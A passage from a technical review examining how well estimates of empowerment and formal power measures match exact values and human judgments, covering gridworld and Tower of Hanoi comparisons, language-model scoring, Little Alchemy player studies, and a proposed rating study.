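An estimate of power can go wrong because it is far from the quantity it approximates, or because that quantity isn't what people mean by power. Researchers can check for the first problem by comparing the estimate with the exact value in environments small enough to calculate it. To check for the second, they would have to ask people how much power someone has in a given situation and compare the answers with the formal value.

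### Variational estimates in small rooms

Mohamed and Rezende compared their decoder-based estimates with exact values in three gridworlds: a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of connected rooms. None had more than 400 states. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it looked five steps ahead. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computed the exact empowerment of every cell, while the neural networks estimated it from images of 20 × 20 pixels. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the middle of the large room, at the centre of the cross, and near the doors of the two rooms. Mohamed and Rezende argue that the location of the maximum is what matters for choosing actions, because an agent that seeks empowerment moves towards it.

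For the two connected rooms, they also report a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. The R² here probably measures how far the estimates are from the exact values, because the square of the correlation, which R² often means, would be about 1.00. If so, the average squared error was 10% of the variance of the exact values. With a correlation this high, nearly all of that error must come from the estimates being uniformly shifted or rescaled. For example, an estimator that made every difference between cells 32% too large or too small would get these two figures.

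The rooms were also an easy test. If moves never fail, the exact empowerment of a cell is the logarithm of the number of cells reachable within five steps. In a large open room, an agent can reach 61 cells from the middle (5.93 bits) and 21 from a corner (4.39 bits). A network that had learned only to judge the distance to the walls could reproduce most of this map. There are 3,125 action sequences and at most 400 starting cells, so 1.25 million trials would cover every combination.

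Exact values soon become infeasible to compute when the contents of a room can change. A 20 × 20 image with only black and white pixels, for example, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible configurations. For rooms with boxes, Mohamed and Rezende instead confirmed that their estimates were low near a fixed box and high near a movable one, as in the box experiments described earlier. This shows that the estimates correctly rise when a box can be moved, but not that they rise by the right number of bits.

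### EELMA and direct counts

Song and colleagues compared EELMA's estimates with a reference value for each state in three versions of Gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94. If both sets of values were roughly normally distributed, the estimates would put about one pair of states in five in the wrong order at a correlation of 0.80, and about one in nine at 0.94.

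The reference that Song and colleagues call "ground truth" is itself an estimate. Their program counts how often each action in each state preceded each later state in the agents' recorded runs, then uses these frequencies as probabilities. This is the plug-in estimator, which tends to be too high for small samples. Suppose agents in the Tower of Hanoi visit one arrangement of disks 200 times, use three different moves there and later reach any of 20 arrangements. The bias formula from the previous section gives an overestimate of 0.14 bits, nearly half of the reference's mean of 0.295 bits in this game. The actual bias depends on how often the agents visited each arrangement.

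Comparing an estimate with this reference also can't reveal errors that both methods share, such as counting the influence of an agent's hidden goal as control, or leaving out actions that the agents never tried.

The number of distinct cases is also small. Four disks on three rods have 81 arrangements, but only 14 if one ignores the rods' labels, as Song and colleagues do when they display the results. In the most confined version of Gridworld, the agent can stand in only two cells.

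### Why the right order is not enough

A rank correlation ignores the size of errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's typical error on the original text was 0.158 bits, more than half of the reference mean. An error this large may not matter to an agent choosing where to move, but an evaluator usually compares averages over many states, and those averages depend on the size of the estimates.

An estimator that ranks states correctly can still rank agents incorrectly, because EELMA's overall score for an agent is an average over the states it visits. Suppose three states have true values of 0, 2 and 3 bits, and an estimator returns 0, 0.5 and 2.5, so the rank correlation is perfect. One agent divides its time equally between the 0-bit and 3-bit states, and another stays in the 2-bit state. The second agent has more effective empowerment, with a true average of 2 bits compared with 1.5 for the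 first, but its estimated average is only 0.5 bits, compared with 1.25 for the first.

The size of an estimate also matters when an alarm goes off above a fixed number of bits, and when comparing estimates from separately trained networks, since each network could rank its own states perfectly and still use a different scale.

### From small worlds to large ones

An estimator that fails in a small world probably won't work in a large one. For example, the learned lower bounds that failed on a single pendulum are poor candidates for use on a website. Success is weaker evidence, because a small world lacks many of the difficulties of a large one.

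In the text games, a short line of text states the full situation, and the same situations keep recurring, unlike the pages of a live website. The games also can't be used to test whether an estimator is accurate for large values. Identifying one of 81 arrangements of disks takes at most 6.34 bits, so the true values always stay below InfoNCE's 8-bit limit.

The comparison with direct counts also used a smaller version of EELMA than the web experiments did. The web version had a larger text encoder and an extra layer in the networks that process the encoder's output.

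### Asking a language model for a score

A much simpler method is to describe a state to a language model and ask how much empowerment it offers. Song and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it a definition of empowerment and a summary of the transitions recorded from each state, then asked for a score from 0 to 10. The scores were 10 to 25 times higher than the reference values, whereas EELMA's errors were between 0.7% and 28%. Song and colleagues conclude that language models can explain the theory of empowerment but can't estimate empowerment accurately.

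The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because the scores and the reference values are in different units. The prompt reserved scores of 9 and 10 for near-deterministic control, while the reference is in bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player has at most three legal moves, plus illegal ones that change nothing, so a single move can carry at most 2 bits. If a model correctly recognised almost complete control and answered 9, as instructed, its score would seem 4.5 times too high compared with this maximum and about 30 times too high compared with the reference mean of 0.295 bits.

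The prompt also defined empowerment as the maximum over policies for a sequence of actions, while the reference measures single actions under the policy the agent actually followed. The sample entry in the prompt gives the number of different actions and next states but not which actions led to which states, so it isn't enough to calculate the mutual information.

It would be fairer to ask for effective empowerment in bits, or to compare only how the two methods rank the states. Song and colleagues do not report a rank correlation for Gemini's scores. It would help show whether asking a language model, which requires no training, gives scores accurate enough for choosing which states to examine more closely.

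### What players look for in Little Alchemy

Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment with questions most people would find easy, such as whether they would rather be rich or poor, sick or healthy, imprisoned or free. The answers fit the idea that people value having options. But people also prefer health because illness hurts, so preferring a situation isn't the same as judging how much power it gives.

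The same problem affects the largest study of empowerment in human behaviour. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks et al., 2023) analysed data from 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720 others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game offers no outside reward, yet some people played for thousands of turns.

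Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce in combination with others. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one. This measure is closer to a reachable-state count than to channel capacity. Since players don't know which combinations will work, the researchers used word meanings to predict how likely each combination was to succeed and what it would produce. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried.

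Players tended to choose combinations with higher predicted empowerment (regression coefficient 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements they had rarely used). They were also more likely to continue playing after discovering an element that led to many others. A successful combination by itself made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

Players who only want their combinations to succeed can appear to want empowerment, because a failed combination produces nothing and so has no empowerment. To separate the two motives, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed alternatives. The coefficient for empowerment was then 0.08, which was still statistically significant. This analysis used the game's true combinations instead of the predicted ones, so its coefficient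 isn't strictly comparable with the original one, but much of the original effect may reflect a desire for success.

A further experiment used two smaller games with identical rules, so the same combinations worked in both. In one, 97 people saw recognisable elements, while in the other, 98 people saw scrambled pictures with meaningless names. Empowerment predicted choices in the first game but not in the second. A measure based only on the rules would give both groups the same power, but the groups differed in whether they could guess what their actions would do. Someone judging how much power a person has might also consider what that person knows.

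*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tests language models in the same game and compares them with the same 29,493 players. The paper treats empowerment as an understanding of what the elements mean, which is even further from channel capacity. Both studies examine what guides exploration, and a player can choose "human" because it seems promising without thinking of it as powerful. Players also never lose an element, and nobody can stop them from using one, so the game lacks situations that are central to ordinary ideas of power.

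### How control feels

Some studies relate empowerment more directly to people's experience of control. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) cites a study by Melnikoff and colleagues that linked maximising empowerment to "flow", the feeling of being absorbed in an activity.

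A small experiment with a video game suggests otherwise. In *Predicting Player Experience without the Player*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2017) built a game in which a robot drives to the right by itself and the player can only make it jump over gaps. A program generated levels with an average empowerment of 0.65 or 0.85 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit while the robot is on the ground, where the player can choose whether to jump, and zero while it is in the air, so levels with long platforms have high average empowerment.

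Eight people, mostly students of game design and related subjects, played both kinds of level while thinking aloud. Almost all said they felt more passive in the levels with high empowerment, where they could jump at almost any time but seldom needed to. Most preferred the levels with low empowerment, which demanded more concentration, and one said it was easy to get into flow in them.

Feeling active differs from having options, so this doesn't show that empowerment measures the wrong thing. A person with a full bank account, for example, has many options but may have little to do. Guckelsberger and colleagues connect empowerment more closely with "effectance", the experience of having an immediate effect on the game, than with control as a whole. Their study had eight participants and collected no ratings, and it was meant to identify the kinds of experience that empowerment might affect.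 But it shows that a questionnaire about "feeling in control" could mislead if participants took the phrase to mean being busy.

The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' user study likewise chose which assistant they preferred, not which one left them with more control. None of these experiments asked people to judge how much power someone has and then compared their answers with several formal measures.

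The MACHIAVELLI benchmark could be used for such a comparison. It consists of text-based adventure games in which a language model labelled scenes for harmful behaviour and gains in power, and people checked a sample of the labels. Each game's script determines where a choice can lead, so one could calculate reachable-state counts and empowerment over a few steps and test whether they rise when the labels indicate a gain in power. Song and colleagues did not use these games. Even a good match would need careful interpretation, because the model may have based a label on a word such as "throne", regardless of what the character can do afterwards.

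### A test that could separate the measures

A better validation would test the estimators and the definitions separately. Researchers should compare estimates with exact values, and also have people rate situations for which the exact values are known. If an estimate then disagreed with people's ratings, researchers could tell whether the estimator or the definition was responsible.

The Tower of Hanoi could provide worlds of increasing size for testing the estimators. Three disks have 27 arrangements and ten have 59,049, still few enough for a computer to list. A simple program with known probabilities for every move could play the game instead of a language model. The exact effective empowerment of any starting arrangement would then follow from the rules and those probabilities. Making moves fail at a known rate would test whether each estimator handles chance correctly. Rewording the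 observations and adding irrelevant text would make the game more like a website.

Running every estimator at each size would show how its error changes as the environment grows. An error that stays at 0.05 bits from 27 to 59,049 arrangements would be much better evidence that an estimator works in larger environments than one good result in a small game. The test should also include states with high empowerment, such as one where a single action sets ten independent switches. Empowerment there is exactly 10 bits, which is above InfoNCE's limit. Researchers should report both errors in bits and rank correlations, using states that were not in the estimator's training data.

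To check the definitions, raters could read short descriptions of two situations and say in which one the person has more power to get what they might want. The raters shouldn't know the formal values or what the researchers expect. Separate groups could answer the same question about "freedom" and "control", because people may use these words differently.

The choice of situations matters more than their number. The main measures all agree on one-step situations without chance, so ratings of those couldn't show which measure is best. Raters should therefore see pairs of situations on which the measures disagree. For each pair, the table shows which situation each measure ranks higher. Individual power uses ζ = 2, and outcomes have independent uniform rewards unless described otherwise.

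| Situation X | Situation Y | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | Four outcomes, each 70% reliable | Y | X | Y | X, narrowly |
| Two certain outcomes | A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes | Y | Equal | X | X |
| Two certain outcomes | One excellent outcome (reward 0.9) whatever the person does | X | X | Y | X |
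| Seven working switches, but no way to reach any of four goals | Frozen switches, but a certain way to reach each goal | X | X | Y, averaged over the four goals | Y |

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises the objection behind the third pair, that a state can have high POWER because it brings large rewards regardless of what the agent does. The paper requires a measure of power to reflect steering rather than luck, to need no assumptions about which goals are likely, to have a meaningful zero and one, and to show how much someone has lost. It finds that POWER fails the first two. Empowerment meets them but fails the last, because a loss in bits doesn't show what the person can still attain. Ratings would show whether ordinary judgments of power also exclude luck. Most people would probably choose X in the third pair, but someone born into a secure fortune may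 seem powerful even if they did nothing to get it.

Paired comparisons could also test the axioms behind individual power. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, for example, makes power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Suppose one person is certain to get medical care but has only a 10% chance of getting a favourite ringtone, and another person has the reverse probabilities. Under neutrality, both have the same power. If raters consistently judged the first person more powerful, the formula would need to give some goals more weight than others.

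About 200 people would have to judge each pair to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60–40 preference from an even split. The researchers should also measure how often raters agree. If two randomly chosen raters agree on only 70% of pairs, even a perfect measure of the majority view would often differ from an individual rater's judgment.
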